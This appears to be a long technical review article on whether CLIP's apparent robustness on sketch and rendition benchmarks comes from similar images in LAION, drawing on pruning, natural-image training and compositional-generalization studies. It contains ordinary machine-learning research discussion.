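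| Test set | Predicted from ImageNet accuracy alone | Predicted from ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.92 | −1.31 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.80 | 7.49 |
| ObjectNet | 6.94 | −1.35 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.70 | 0.38 |

The 39-point advantage on ImageNet-Sketch disappears, as does most of the advantage on ImageNet-R. The effective robustness measured for these public models may be somewhat too low. The LAION test images came from LAION-400M, the models' training set, so the models had probably trained on many of them. That would raise their LAION accuracy and the accuracy predicted from it. But Shi and colleagues' own LAION models, which trained without the test images, also had an average effective robustness near zero on ImageNet-Sketch (−1.10 points).

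The 30-point gap shows that training on the pruned LAION data gives much better results on sketches than training on ImageNet does, but not that CLIP copes better with images unlike anything in its own training data. Pruning left many drawings in LAION, and a model that had simply learned from many drawings would also be far above the ImageNet line. This weakens Mayilvahanan and colleagues' interpretation of the gap as a sign that CLIP has learned more general features.

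Shi and colleagues also don't show that CLIP generalises poorly. Their second test set comes from LAION, so it probably contains drawings and other renditions. If so, accuracy on it partly measures the skill that ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test, and adjusting for that accuracy removes the skill from the comparison. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the standard shifted test sets may be less out-of-distribution for models trained on web data.

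Their criticism does not change the measured effect of the pruning. The drop from 50.21% to 44.78% is a difference between two CLIP models on the same sketches, so it does not depend on the line or the choice of ordinary test set. However CLIP's advantage should be measured, a CLIP model trained without the closest matches to the test images keeps about 89% of its former accuracy on sketches.

Testing the pruned models on Shi and colleagues' LAION images would combine the two methods. Sketch-pruning removed only 4% of the data, so accuracy on those images would probably change little, and the formula would predict almost the same sketch accuracy as before. The pruned model's actual sketch accuracy would then be about five points below the prediction. A large drop in accuracy on the LAION images would instead suggest that the pruning had damaged CLIP's ability to recognise web images in general.

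### The search for a replication

The pruning results date from 2023 and come from one small model design, one web collection and one similarity encoder. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found no repeat of matched pruning at a larger scale or with a different encoder. The searches covered only arXiv, so a replication may exist elsewhere.

Two related papers use other methods. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines how the mix of visual styles in the training data affects CLIP. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) studies domain contamination, where the training data contain other images in the test set's style, by applying an unlearning procedure to an already trained CLIP model.

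## The sketches and paintings that pruning left in the data

Sample contamination occurs when the training data contains copies or near-copies of particular test images. Domain contamination covers any other training images in the test set's style, whatever they show. If ImageNet-Sketch includes a pencil drawing of a violin, a copy of that drawing in LAION is sample contamination. Other pencil drawings in LAION, whether of violins, kettles or horses, are domain contamination.

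Matched pruning removed many images besides copies of test images, but it left in every drawing that was not an especially close match to a test image. CLIP could therefore still learn from drawings, so its score of 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch after sketch-pruning does not measure how well it handles an unfamiliar style.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not measured CLIP's true OOD performance and did not claim to. To measure it, they would have had to remove every image of a domain, which requires a classifier that misses almost none of them. They also didn't know what such a classifier should count as part of the domain, such as whether sketches should include kinds that never appear in ImageNet-Sketch, tattoos, or a small drawing on a mug in a photograph. They found the boundary even less clear for ImageNet-A, whose images share only that a ResNet-50 misclassified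 them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, a benchmark of artificial image distortions, likewise note that rigorously measuring how OOD a test set is requires a precise definition of both domains.

### Sorting LAION by style

In October 2024, the five researchers behind the pruning paper and two new co-authors released *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted for 2025. They now used texture to divide images into natural images and renditions, instead of trying to separate sketches from everything else. Images that keep fine-grained texture count as natural, even if they are blurry, grainy or watermarked, while those with flat or simplified texture count as renditions, even if the drawn object sits on a real wall or bedsheet. A third label, ambiguous, covers images that mix the two, images that mainly show text, and borderline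 cases. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back, for example, is labeled ambiguous.

One person labelled 19,000 LAION-200M images this way, and 1,000 from each of 12 test sets. A rough classifier suggested a label for each image, and the labeller checked the suggestions 25 at a time, at a rate of 750 to 1,000 images an hour. Two more people later relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images. The majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

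The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images and kept the remaining 6,000 for validation and testing. All the classifiers started from a CLIP ViT-L/14. To detect natural images, the researchers chose a version of this model fine-tuned to predict the three labels. To detect renditions, they chose a method that estimates the ratio of an image's probabilities under two distributions. This is a second use of CLIP to measure images, but here human labels define the categories.

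The researchers measured the classifiers' mistakes using precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall, the share of the class that the classifier finds. They set each classifier's threshold so that precision was 98% on the validation images. At that setting, the natural classifier found only 44% of the natural images in the LAION test sample, and the rendition classifier found 41% of the renditions.

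Low recall matters less than the 2023 discussion suggested, because the team did not have to find every rendition. They could build a training set without renditions by keeping only the images that were almost certainly natural. Only 28% of LAION-200M passed this test, so most of the data was discarded.

### Counting the renditions in the pruned data

Before training new CLIP models, the team ran the classifiers on the datasets from 2023. They counted images at the strict thresholds for a lower bound, and at the classifiers' default thresholds for a more balanced estimate. If the two classifiers disagreed about an image, the team called it ambiguous. The table is based on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' counts.

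| Dataset | Renditions, default thresholds | Renditions, strict thresholds | Share of LAION-200M's renditions removed (default, strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 27.7 million (13.86%) | 15.7 million (7.90%) | – |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 24.0 million (12.5%) | 13.3 million (6.9%) | 13%, 16% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 24.3 million (12.5%) | 13.3 million (6.9%) | 12%, 15% |
| Combined-pruned | 22.2 million (11.83%) | 12.0 million (6.40%) | 20%, 24% |

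Even the combined pruning removed only a fifth to a quarter of the renditions. By the strict count, 11,999,276 remained, a figure given in the paper's text as around 11 million, apparently rounded down.

By the strict count, ImageNet-Train has only about 5,000 renditions (images in the style of ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R). The pruned LAION still contained more than 2,000 times as many.

The true number of renditions is probably higher than either count. If the rendition classifier finds 41% of renditions at the strict threshold, and it found that 7.90% of LAION-200M were renditions, the real share would be around 19%. Of the 13,000 hand-labelled images used for training, 23% were renditions. At either share, LAION-200M would have something like 40 million renditions. Combined-pruning deleted only about 12 million images, so even if every one had been a rendition, well over half of the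 renditions would have remained.

Pruning also deleted many other images. At the default thresholds, the proportions before and after pruning imply that about 5.5 million of the removed images were renditions, 3.5 million were ambiguous and 3.2 million were natural. The four photographic test sets account for at most 1.1 million removals, so pruning must have removed at least two million natural images because they were too similar to a sketch or another rendition. For example, a LAION photograph of a violin on a white background may be more similar to a violin sketch than any ImageNet photograph is. Some of these removals may also be due to natural images in ImageNet-R, since the classifiers label about 10% of its images as natural.

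### Training CLIP on natural images alone

The audit showed that renditions remained in the data, but it did not test whether CLIP's robustness depended on them. To test this, the researchers used the strict classifiers to extract two datasets from LAION-200M: LAION-Natural, with about 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. They then trained ViT-B/32 CLIP models from scratch, again for 32 passes through the data.

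LAION-Natural was compared with a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size. Two mixed datasets, called LAION-Mix, replace 13 million and 16 million of LAION-Natural's images with images from LAION-Rendition. All four training sets have about 57 million images, so differences in accuracy do not come from the amount of data.

They also tested on DomainNet, which shows 345 classes as photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles. The natural average covers ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet's photographs. The rendition average covers ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and the other five parts of DomainNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

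| Training set | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets | Natural, cleaned | Rendition, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Mix with 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Mix with 16 million renditions | 36.92 | 41.46 | 38.58 | 42.07 |

Training CLIP only on the natural images in LAION-Natural, instead of on a random sample, nearly halved its accuracy on renditions, from 40.66% to 21.98%, and lowered its accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. Replacing 13 million of those natural images with renditions brought average accuracy on renditions back to 40.48%. The second comparison is better controlled because the mixed dataset differs from LAION-Natural only in the swapped images, whereas the random sample differs in several ways,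 including its many ambiguous images.

The cleaned columns correct for images of the wrong kind in the test sets. Of 1,000 ImageNet-Sketch images that the team labelled by hand, 49 were natural. A model trained on photographs can classify these correctly without recognising any sketches. After the classifiers removed images that didn't clearly belong, the LAION-Natural model's rendition average fell to 17.81%, or 45% of the random sample's. But the low recall affects this step too. ImageNet-Sketch shrank from 50,889 images to 34,564, far more than its few natural images can explain, so the cleaned sets leave out many real renditions and overrepresent the most typical ones.

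The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller datasets, down to 4 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, CLIP trained on natural images reached around 0.4 times the accuracy of CLIP trained on an equally large random sample. Training on more natural images raised accuracy on renditions, but this ratio hardly changed.

Effective robustness followed the same pattern. On the photographic shifts ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, models trained on LAION-Natural were as far above the line for ImageNet-trained models as those trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the LAION-Natural models were much closer to that line.

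ImageNet also contains a few renditions, which could have complicated this comparison by helping the ImageNet-trained models. To check, the team trained some ResNet-50 classifiers on about a million ImageNet images classified as natural, and others on random ImageNet samples of similar size. Accuracy did not differ significantly on any test set, so the renditions evidently contribute little.

### Why both results can hold

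In the 2023 paper, CLIP lost 11% of its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch when trained without the LAION images most like the test sketches. In the 2024 paper, it lost about half of its average accuracy on the rendition test sets when trained without renditions. The two papers removed different images, and their results are consistent if CLIP can learn from some renditions most of what it would learn from others.

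To label a test sketch of a violin, CLIP must have learned what violins look like and that a few black lines on white paper can depict a solid object. It can learn both from a near-copy of the sketch or from other violin drawings, and it may learn much of the same from drawings of cellos and guitars. Matched pruning removes the near-copy and the closest lookalikes but leaves millions of other drawings. LAION-Natural excludes nearly all drawings, so CLIP has to learn how drawings depict things almost entirely from photographs.

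Rendition counts support this account. A random 57-million-image sample of LAION-200M contains only about 4.5 million renditions by the strict count, or 8 million by the default count, and this was enough for 40.66% accuracy. Combined-pruned still had at least 12 million. The team also gradually added renditions to fixed sets of natural images. A relatively small number was enough for good accuracy on renditions, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer. If the first few million renditions produce most of the accuracy gain, removing a quarter of a much larger set should lower accuracy only slightly.

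Photographs also help CLIP recognise renditions. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural still got 22% of the rendition images right, whereas guessing among hundreds of classes would get less than 1%. The 22% could slightly overstate what CLIP learns from photographs, because the natural classifier made mistakes. At the error rates measured on hand-labelled images, LAION-Natural would contain very roughly half a million to a million images that the labeller would not have called natural, though many of these are probably ambiguous rather than plain drawings.

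The recovery to 40.48% with LAION-Mix doesn't by itself show that renditions help without close matches among them. Renditions that matched pruning had removed make up 24% of LAION-Rendition. If the 13 million renditions in LAION-Mix were a random selection, about 3 million of them were closer to an ImageNet test image than any ImageNet training image is. The 2023 results make it likely that renditions help without these close matches, since CLIP kept most of its accuracy after losing them. No run tested this directly by adding to LAION-Natural only the 12 million renditions that survived combined-pruning. If accuracy in such a run recovered almost as far as with LAION-Mix, the close matches would clearly be unnecessary.

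That run would still not show whether the drawings have to depict the tested objects. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* finds that models whose training data includes the tested classes in the test style still do better than models trained on a wide range of other styles instead.

### What the later paper overturns

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that their 2024 result "directly challenges" their own 2023 paper. It overturns one of that paper's interpretations, that the pruned model's 30-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch was a sign that LAION's scale and diversity had taught CLIP more general features. *Feature contamination* (2024), a study of why neural networks fail on shifted data, went further and cited the pruning experiments as evidence that CLIP must have learned representations that generalise out of distribution, and had not simply memorised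 the test distribution.

The pruned training data still contained sketches and paintings, so the test sets were not out of distribution in style. When the researchers removed these images too, most of CLIP's advantage on renditions disappeared. LAION's diversity still matters for these test sets, but mainly because it includes renditions, for which tens of millions of varied photographs were a poor substitute.

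The 2024 experiments do not contradict the narrower 2023 claim that highly similar images are not the main source of CLIP's accuracy, because they never removed those images separately. The accuracies measured after matched pruning also remain valid.

The later result doesn't explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet either. Models trained on LAION-Natural kept their full effective robustness on the photographic test sets, so that lead does not depend on renditions. It could come from LAION's photographs showing unusual viewpoints and backgrounds more often than ImageNet's do. A classifier for texture would not detect that difference.

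Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate their case in the 2024 paper's abstract, where they write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". On renditions, the LAION-Natural model was still about half as accurate as the model trained on the random sample, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers say that CLIP generalises slightly, though much less than people had assumed. Their project page repeats the abstract, but its one-line summary is milder and fits the results better. There they write that renditions in the training data "significantly influenced" CLIP's performance on such test sets.

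Later papers have mostly accepted the finding. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, cite it as evidence that test sets defined by style are not out-of-distribution for LAION-400M. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, by a separate group at the University of California, Davis, assumes that web data have contaminated the usual benchmarks. The group tried to make a trained CLIP model forget DomainNet, and its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 80.5% to 73.3% on its photographs, so the damage was not limited to drawn styles.

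### Limits of the natural-image experiment

The large ambiguous class is the main gap in the experiment. It covers 25% of LAION-200M at the default thresholds and 64% at the strict ones, because it then also includes every ordinary photograph or drawing that the classifiers label with less than near certainty. LAION-Natural excludes all of these images. Some of them mix photographic and drawn elements, such as a photograph of a hand drawing an aeroplane, and could help CLIP connect the two styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect such mixed images to improve performance considerably, but they didn't test this. The drop from 40.66% to 21.98% may therefore partly reflect the loss of ambiguous images, although the recovery with LAION-Mix shows that clear renditions are enough to reverse it.

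The researchers did not control which objects appear in the two datasets, and they expect the objects to differ. People draw some things, such as dragons, much more often than they photograph them. If LAION-Rendition has more pictures of the tested classes than the natural images it replaced, part of the recovery comes from training on more examples of those objects, in any style. The results on the natural test sets limit how large this effect can be, because many more examples of the tested objects would probably have helped there too, and swapping in 13 million renditions changed the average on those sets by only 0.4 points.

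The conclusion also may not hold at larger scale. The researchers argue that it should hold for larger datasets, because the ratio between the two kinds of training hardly changed from 4 million to 57 million images, a 14-fold range. OpenAI's dataset of 400 million pairs is about seven times larger still. All the CLIP models in the study had the small ViT-B/32 design. For larger networks, the researchers rely on earlier evidence, including work by Fang and colleagues, that effective robustness depends much more on the training distribution than on the architecture.

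Finally, the experiment covers only one pair of domains, natural images and renditions, which are unusually easy to separate. At full size, it tests only how training on natural images carries over to renditions, because LAION-Rendition is too small to train a comparable model on renditions alone. The team expects similar results for other styles and conditions wherever someone can label a small set of examples, but concedes that some shifts are hard to characterise. ObjectNet's photographs from odd angles and ImageNet-A's hard photographs are probably among them, because they have the same texture as the photographs CLIP learns from.

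## Possible explanations for the accuracy that remains

CLIP still classified 44.78% of the test sketches correctly after sketch-pruning, which left LAION with no closer matches for them than ImageNet has. Training without renditions roughly halves accuracy on stylised images, so the drawings that pruning left in the data probably account for much of that score. CLIP might combine what it learned from drawings of other things with what it learned from photographs of the tested object. It might instead rely on the remaining drawings of the object itself, which are fairly similar to the test sketch but not close matches. CLIP might also do well on any object that appears often enough in LAION, whatever the style.

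### Combining known objects with known styles

Compositional generalization means recognising a new combination of a known object and a known style, such as a sketched dog after seeing dog photographs and cat sketches. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether this ability explains their result, because the pruned data still contained sketches of many other animals and objects.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues at the University of Freiburg studied the question using training sets in which they controlled which objects appeared in which styles. They combined ImageNet-Captions, a set of captioned photographs that Fang and colleagues had collected, with the photographs from DomainNet. They then added selections of DomainNet's clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles ("quickdraw"),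 with captions made from templates.

They reserved 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes for testing, including banana, lion, saxophone and traffic light. All the models trained on photographs of these 15 classes. With sketches as the test style, the four training set-ups were:

1. Photographs only.
2. Photographs, plus all 345 classes in every other style, but no sketches.
3. Photographs, plus sketches of the 330 classes not reserved for testing.
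4. Photographs, sketches of those 330 classes, and all 345 classes in every other style.

The test images were always sketches of the 15 reserved classes, and CLIP had to choose among all 345 class names. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on data that included sketches of the 15 classes. They then repeated the experiment with each of the other styles in place of sketches. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

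| Training data | Sketch | Clip art | Painting | Infographic | Quickdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 11.8 | 0.8 |
| Photographs and other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Photographs and test style (330 classes) | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Photographs, other styles and test style (330 classes) | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 12.7 | 1.7 |
| Photographs, other styles and test style (all 345 classes) | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 51.5 |

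Adding other styles to the photographs, but no sketches from DomainNet, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. When the researchers added the styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

Adding sketches of the 330 other classes lowered accuracy slightly, to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training showed one of those 330 classes, so the model may have learned to favour their names whenever it was given a sketch. To test this, they replaced these sketches with ImageNet-Sketch images of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers, and accuracy rose to 36.9%. In further runs, they kept the new sketches and varied how many of the 330 classes also appeared as sketches. Accuracy mostly rose as that number fell, so overlap with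 the possible answers does seem to reduce accuracy.

The 36.9% is fairly close to the 44.3% that CLIP reached with sketches of the tested classes. But the training data also included clip art and paintings of bananas, so the model had more to draw on than banana photographs and sketches of other things. Without those other styles, the model trained on photographs and the ImageNet-Sketch drawings scored 27.1%, only 7.6 points more than with photographs alone. The corresponding model with sketches of the tested classes scored 50.3%. Combining photographs of the tested objects with sketches of other objects therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between having no sketches and having sketches of the tested objects. With the other styles included, the corresponding figure was about 70%.

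These percentages are approximate. The comparison models trained on DomainNet's own sketches of all 345 classes, not on the ImageNet-Sketch drawings, so their scores are not strict upper limits.

### The failure on quickdraw

On quickdraw, CLIP's ability to recognize doodles barely transferred to classes it had been trained on only in other styles. After training with all the other styles and with doodles of 330 classes, it classified 50.7% of doodles correctly for those classes, but only 1.7% for the 15 classes whose doodles were left out of training.

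Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. Half of them named the style, which might have led CLIP to place doodles in a separate part of the embedding space. With captions that never named a style, the embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen classes was still only 0.7%.

The researchers then examined the layers before the final embedding. For each class and style, they identified the neurons that most influenced CLIP's output and the strongest connections leading to them. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with other styles, and their intermediate representations were less similar to those of the other styles. On a measure of similarity between these networks of neurons, doodles averaged 0.218 and the other styles 0.268. The researchers concluded that CLIP had learned a largely separate way of processing doodles. This works for objects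 that appeared as doodles in training, but it doesn't use what CLIP learned about other objects from photographs or clip art.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation, and the difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is modest. The researchers did not test whether making CLIP share more of its processing between styles improves accuracy. Doodles may also contain too little detail for features learned from other pictures to be useful.

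The failure on twenty-second doodles matters for the LAION result because it means that composition depends on the style. Composition worked better on pencil drawings and clip art, which are probably more typical of ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than doodles are.

### Reading the pruning result as composition

Kempf and colleagues suggest that composition could be the main reason CLIP kept its accuracy after matched pruning, though they say further analysis must rule out other factors. They compare the unpruned LAION-200M to their training data that includes sketches of the tested classes, and the pruned versions to their data that has many styles but sketches only of other things. The losses are similar. CLIP kept 83% of its accuracy on sketches in their experiment (36.9%, down from 44.3%) and 89% after sketch-pruning (44.78%, down from 50.21%).

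Training on photographs alone also gave similar results at the two scales. In the Freiburg experiment, the model trained only on photographs reached 44% of the accuracy of the model trained with sketches of the tested classes. On the cleaned rendition test sets, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural reached 45% of the accuracy of CLIP trained on a random LAION sample.

But matched pruning did not remove all sketches of the tested objects, as the comparison assumes it did. If the threshold for a test sketch of a violin is 0.65, pruning would remove a LAION violin drawing with a similarity of 0.70 but could keep one with a similarity of 0.62 that shows the violin from another side. CLIP could then learn what a drawn violin looks like directly from that drawing, without composition.

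The published counts don't show how many drawings of each class survived pruning. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches of each class, and a LAION drawing stays only if its similarity to each sketch is below that sketch's threshold. Pruning therefore probably removed most typical violin drawings, though unusual ones had a better chance of surviving. If many drawings survived, the 89% overstates what CLIP can do by composition alone.

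The difference in scale is another reason for caution. The Freiburg training sets had between about 0.5 and 10 million images, compared with roughly 190 million in the pruned LAION. Kempf and colleagues are confident that their findings hold across dataset sizes, because they saw similar trends when they replaced ImageNet-Captions with CC3M or CC12M, two larger collections of captioned web images. The effect of adding other styles became much smaller, though:

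| Base dataset | Photographs only | With other styles | Gain on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 19.6% | 31.8% | 12.2 points |
| CC3M | 31.5% | 35.1% | 3.6 points |
| CC12M | 48.3% | 51.2% | 2.9 points |

The first row comes from a separate set of figures and differs slightly from the three-run averages above. Kempf and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to the drawings already in CC3M and CC12M, which make the label "photographs only" inaccurate. On CC12M, that model scored 48.3% on sketches before the researchers added any. The DomainNet images also make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the two larger datasets poor tests of composition, so the clearest evidence comes from the smallest one.

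The network design also affects the size of the gain. With a ViT-S/32, a smaller version of the ViT-B/32 used in the LAION experiments, adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches only from 5.9% to 8.2%. Vision transformers tend to need a lot of training data, so this result is weak evidence of how a ViT-B/32 behaves on LAION.

### Fairly similar images below the threshold

The 8.86 million LAION images that sketch-pruning left just inside the similarity thresholds could also account for much of CLIP's remaining accuracy.

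The Freiburg experiments give some indirect support. Kempf and colleagues started with training data that had no sketches of the 15 tested classes, then added such sketches in steps. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added and was highest with the full set. If LAION behaves similarly, many ordinary violin drawings would help CLIP with a test sketch of a violin, even if none of them closely matches it. The drawings would not all help equally, since some captions may not name the object.

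This explanation overlaps with composition. A drawing of a cello may fall just below the similarity threshold for pruning when compared with a test sketch of a violin. If CLIP learns from that drawing how bowed instruments look when drawn, it is both using a fairly similar image and composing. An experiment can determine whether CLIP needs drawings of the tested object, or whether photographs of that object and drawings of other things are enough.

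Lowering the similarity thresholds would not settle this, because it would remove violin and cello drawings together. The experiment has to select drawings by what they show. Kempf and colleagues propose LAION-Natural, the set of 57 million photographs, as the base for a larger version of their study, which they lacked the computing power to run. To apply it to the pruning result, one could choose 100 ImageNet classes and train two CLIP models:

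1. The first trains on LAION-Natural and several million renditions from the sketch-pruned data, none of which shows any of the 100 classes.
2. The second trains on the same photographs and the same number of renditions, but these include the renditions of the 100 classes that survived pruning.

Both models would classify sketches of the 100 classes. If they scored about the same, composition would be enough to explain the remaining accuracy. If the first model scored much lower, CLIP would depend on the fairly similar drawings of the tested objects. The models should choose only among the 100 class names. Otherwise, the first model might learn the shortcut that Kempf and colleagues found and assign every sketch to a class it had seen in drawings.

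The hard part would be finding every rendition of the 100 classes, because captions often omit what an image shows. An automatic image tagger could help, and excluding too many renditions would be safer than excluding too few.

A third model could show whether the drawings of other things must closely resemble the test images to help. It would train on the first model's data, but with the cello drawings and other images just below the similarity thresholds replaced by less similar renditions. If its accuracy held up, CLIP would need only general exposure to drawings.

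### How often an object appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* that CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends largely on how often the concept appears in training. They compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 benchmarks and counted them in five training datasets, including LAION-400M. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept's name and RAM++, an automatic image tagger, detected the concept in the picture.

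Across CLIP models with different designs and training sets, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training images with the concept)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained with each tenfold increase in a concept's training images. Suppose b is 10. If CLIP gets 40% accuracy on a concept with 1,000 training images, it needs 10,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%.

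More than two thirds of concepts appeared in a negligible share of the training data. Udandarao and colleagues collected new test images for 290 of the rarest, such as eggnog and the worm snake, and CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these images than on ImageNet. Larger models seemed to narrow that gap.

Frequent concepts are also likely to have more training images that closely match the test images, so similarity alone might explain why accuracy rises with concept frequency. To test this, the researchers removed the 50 million LAION-200M images most similar to ImageNet-Val, trained a ViT-B/32 on the rest, and tested it on 17 classification and two retrieval benchmarks. Accuracy was substantially lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

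The control makes it unlikely that close matches alone explain why CLIP does better on common concepts. In the main text, the researchers write that they removed the images most similar to the test sets, but according to their appendix they used only ImageNet-Val to choose them, so many close matches to images in the other benchmarks, such as those of aircraft models or textures, may have remained. The control also doesn't rule out fairly similar images as a cause, since a common object will usually have more of those too.

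The evidence from Udandarao and colleagues is mostly correlational, since common objects could also be easier to recognise. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. Its method, DynamiCS, trains CLIP on LAION-400M but shows it images of rare concepts more often. It was more accurate on rare ImageNet classes than RECLIP, an existing method for training with less compute, and barely less accurate on common ones, while processing half as many images. This suggests that frequency itself affects accuracy, though some common classes had lower accuracy than the straight line predicts.

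### Known parts and familiar pairs

If CLIP composes well, it should need many training examples of each part but few or none of the combination. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with combinations of objects. It used two standard sets of captioned photographs, in which CLIP has to find the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image. For each CLIP model, it kept the test examples whose objects had all appeared in that model's training data, but never all together.

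When searching for images, CLIP did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, it did only slightly worse. Its success rose steadily with the average frequency of the objects, computed as a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n)

If one object has 100,000 training images and another has 10, their geometric mean is 1,000, far below their ordinary average of about 50,000. A rare object therefore limits performance on combinations that include it. Wiedemer and colleagues concluded that CLIP learns to recognise objects independently of what else is in the picture.

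However, some of the combinations may not have been new. The researchers counted an object in a training image only if the caption also named it, so a photograph of a dog beside a lamp would not count as a combination if its caption mentioned only the dog. By this method, 89–98% of the examples in the caption search counted as new. The researchers attribute this to background objects that captions often leave out. They studied only objects because styles were harder to label reliably, but they expect similar results for combinations of texture and shape.

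Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pairing does matter. They measured how strongly two words go together in LAION-400M's captions by their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in a caption, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. The PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative if less often. Dividing by the separate probabilities removes the effect of one word being rare.

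Qu and Xie used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from an ImageNet class with a second object. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet class. It was 14 percentage points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of three bigger models.

The generator may have drawn unusual pairs less clearly. But Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of second objects into real ImageNet photographs, without changing the main object, and still found a gap of 10 points. The second object may also help CLIP recognise the first when the two usually appear together, which would raise accuracy on familiar pairs even if CLIP can recognise each object separately.

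The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they made different comparisons. Wiedemer and colleagues compared combinations that had appeared in training with ones that had not, while Qu and Xie compared the most and least strongly associated pairs. CLIP may handle a new pair fairly well and still do better on a very familiar one.

Experiments on simpler images suggest that composition depends on the variety of the training data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. If each property has ten values, there are 100 combinations, and the researchers might train a network on only two combinations for each value and test it on the rest. More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones, but a greater variety of values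 and combinations did. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. When the number of training images was fixed at between 5,000 and 15,000, covering more combinations of colour and shape helped more than including more images of each one.

With enough variety, the networks in the study by Uselis and colleagues learned embeddings in which each property contributes a separate part, and the parts add up. Applied to objects and styles, this would mean

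embedding(violin sketch) ≈ embedding(violin photograph) + embedding(cello sketch) − embedding(cello photograph)

A model with such embeddings could place a violin sketch roughly where it belongs without having been trained on one. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the parts add up exactly, two combinations for each value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others. When they tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, it did better than chance on new combinations but was far from perfect, which suggests that its embeddings only partly have this structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) examines many more CLIP and DINO models and argues that such a structure is necessary for this kind of generalization.

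LAION shows many objects in several styles, which probably helps CLIP learn to recognise objects regardless of style. Matched pruning left most of that variety in place.

### Comparing the explanations with the LAION results

Object frequency alone cannot explain CLIP's accuracy on sketches, because CLIP also needs to have seen the style. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural did almost as well on photographs as CLIP trained on a random LAION sample, so it had evidently learned the objects about equally well. But it was only about half as accurate on renditions.

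One could account for this by treating the style as another part in the geometric mean that Wiedemer and colleagues use. This goes beyond what they tested, but it makes the predictions easy to compare. Training on LAION-Natural reduces the frequency of renditions to almost nothing, so the average for a violin sketch collapses. By the strict classifier count, sketch-pruning removed about 16% of the renditions. If it also removed, say, a tenth of the violin pictures, the average would fall to

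√(0.90 × 0.84) ≈ 0.87

of its former value. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of this average, such a small decrease should hardly matter. The formula thus correctly predicts a large loss without renditions and a small one after matched pruning.

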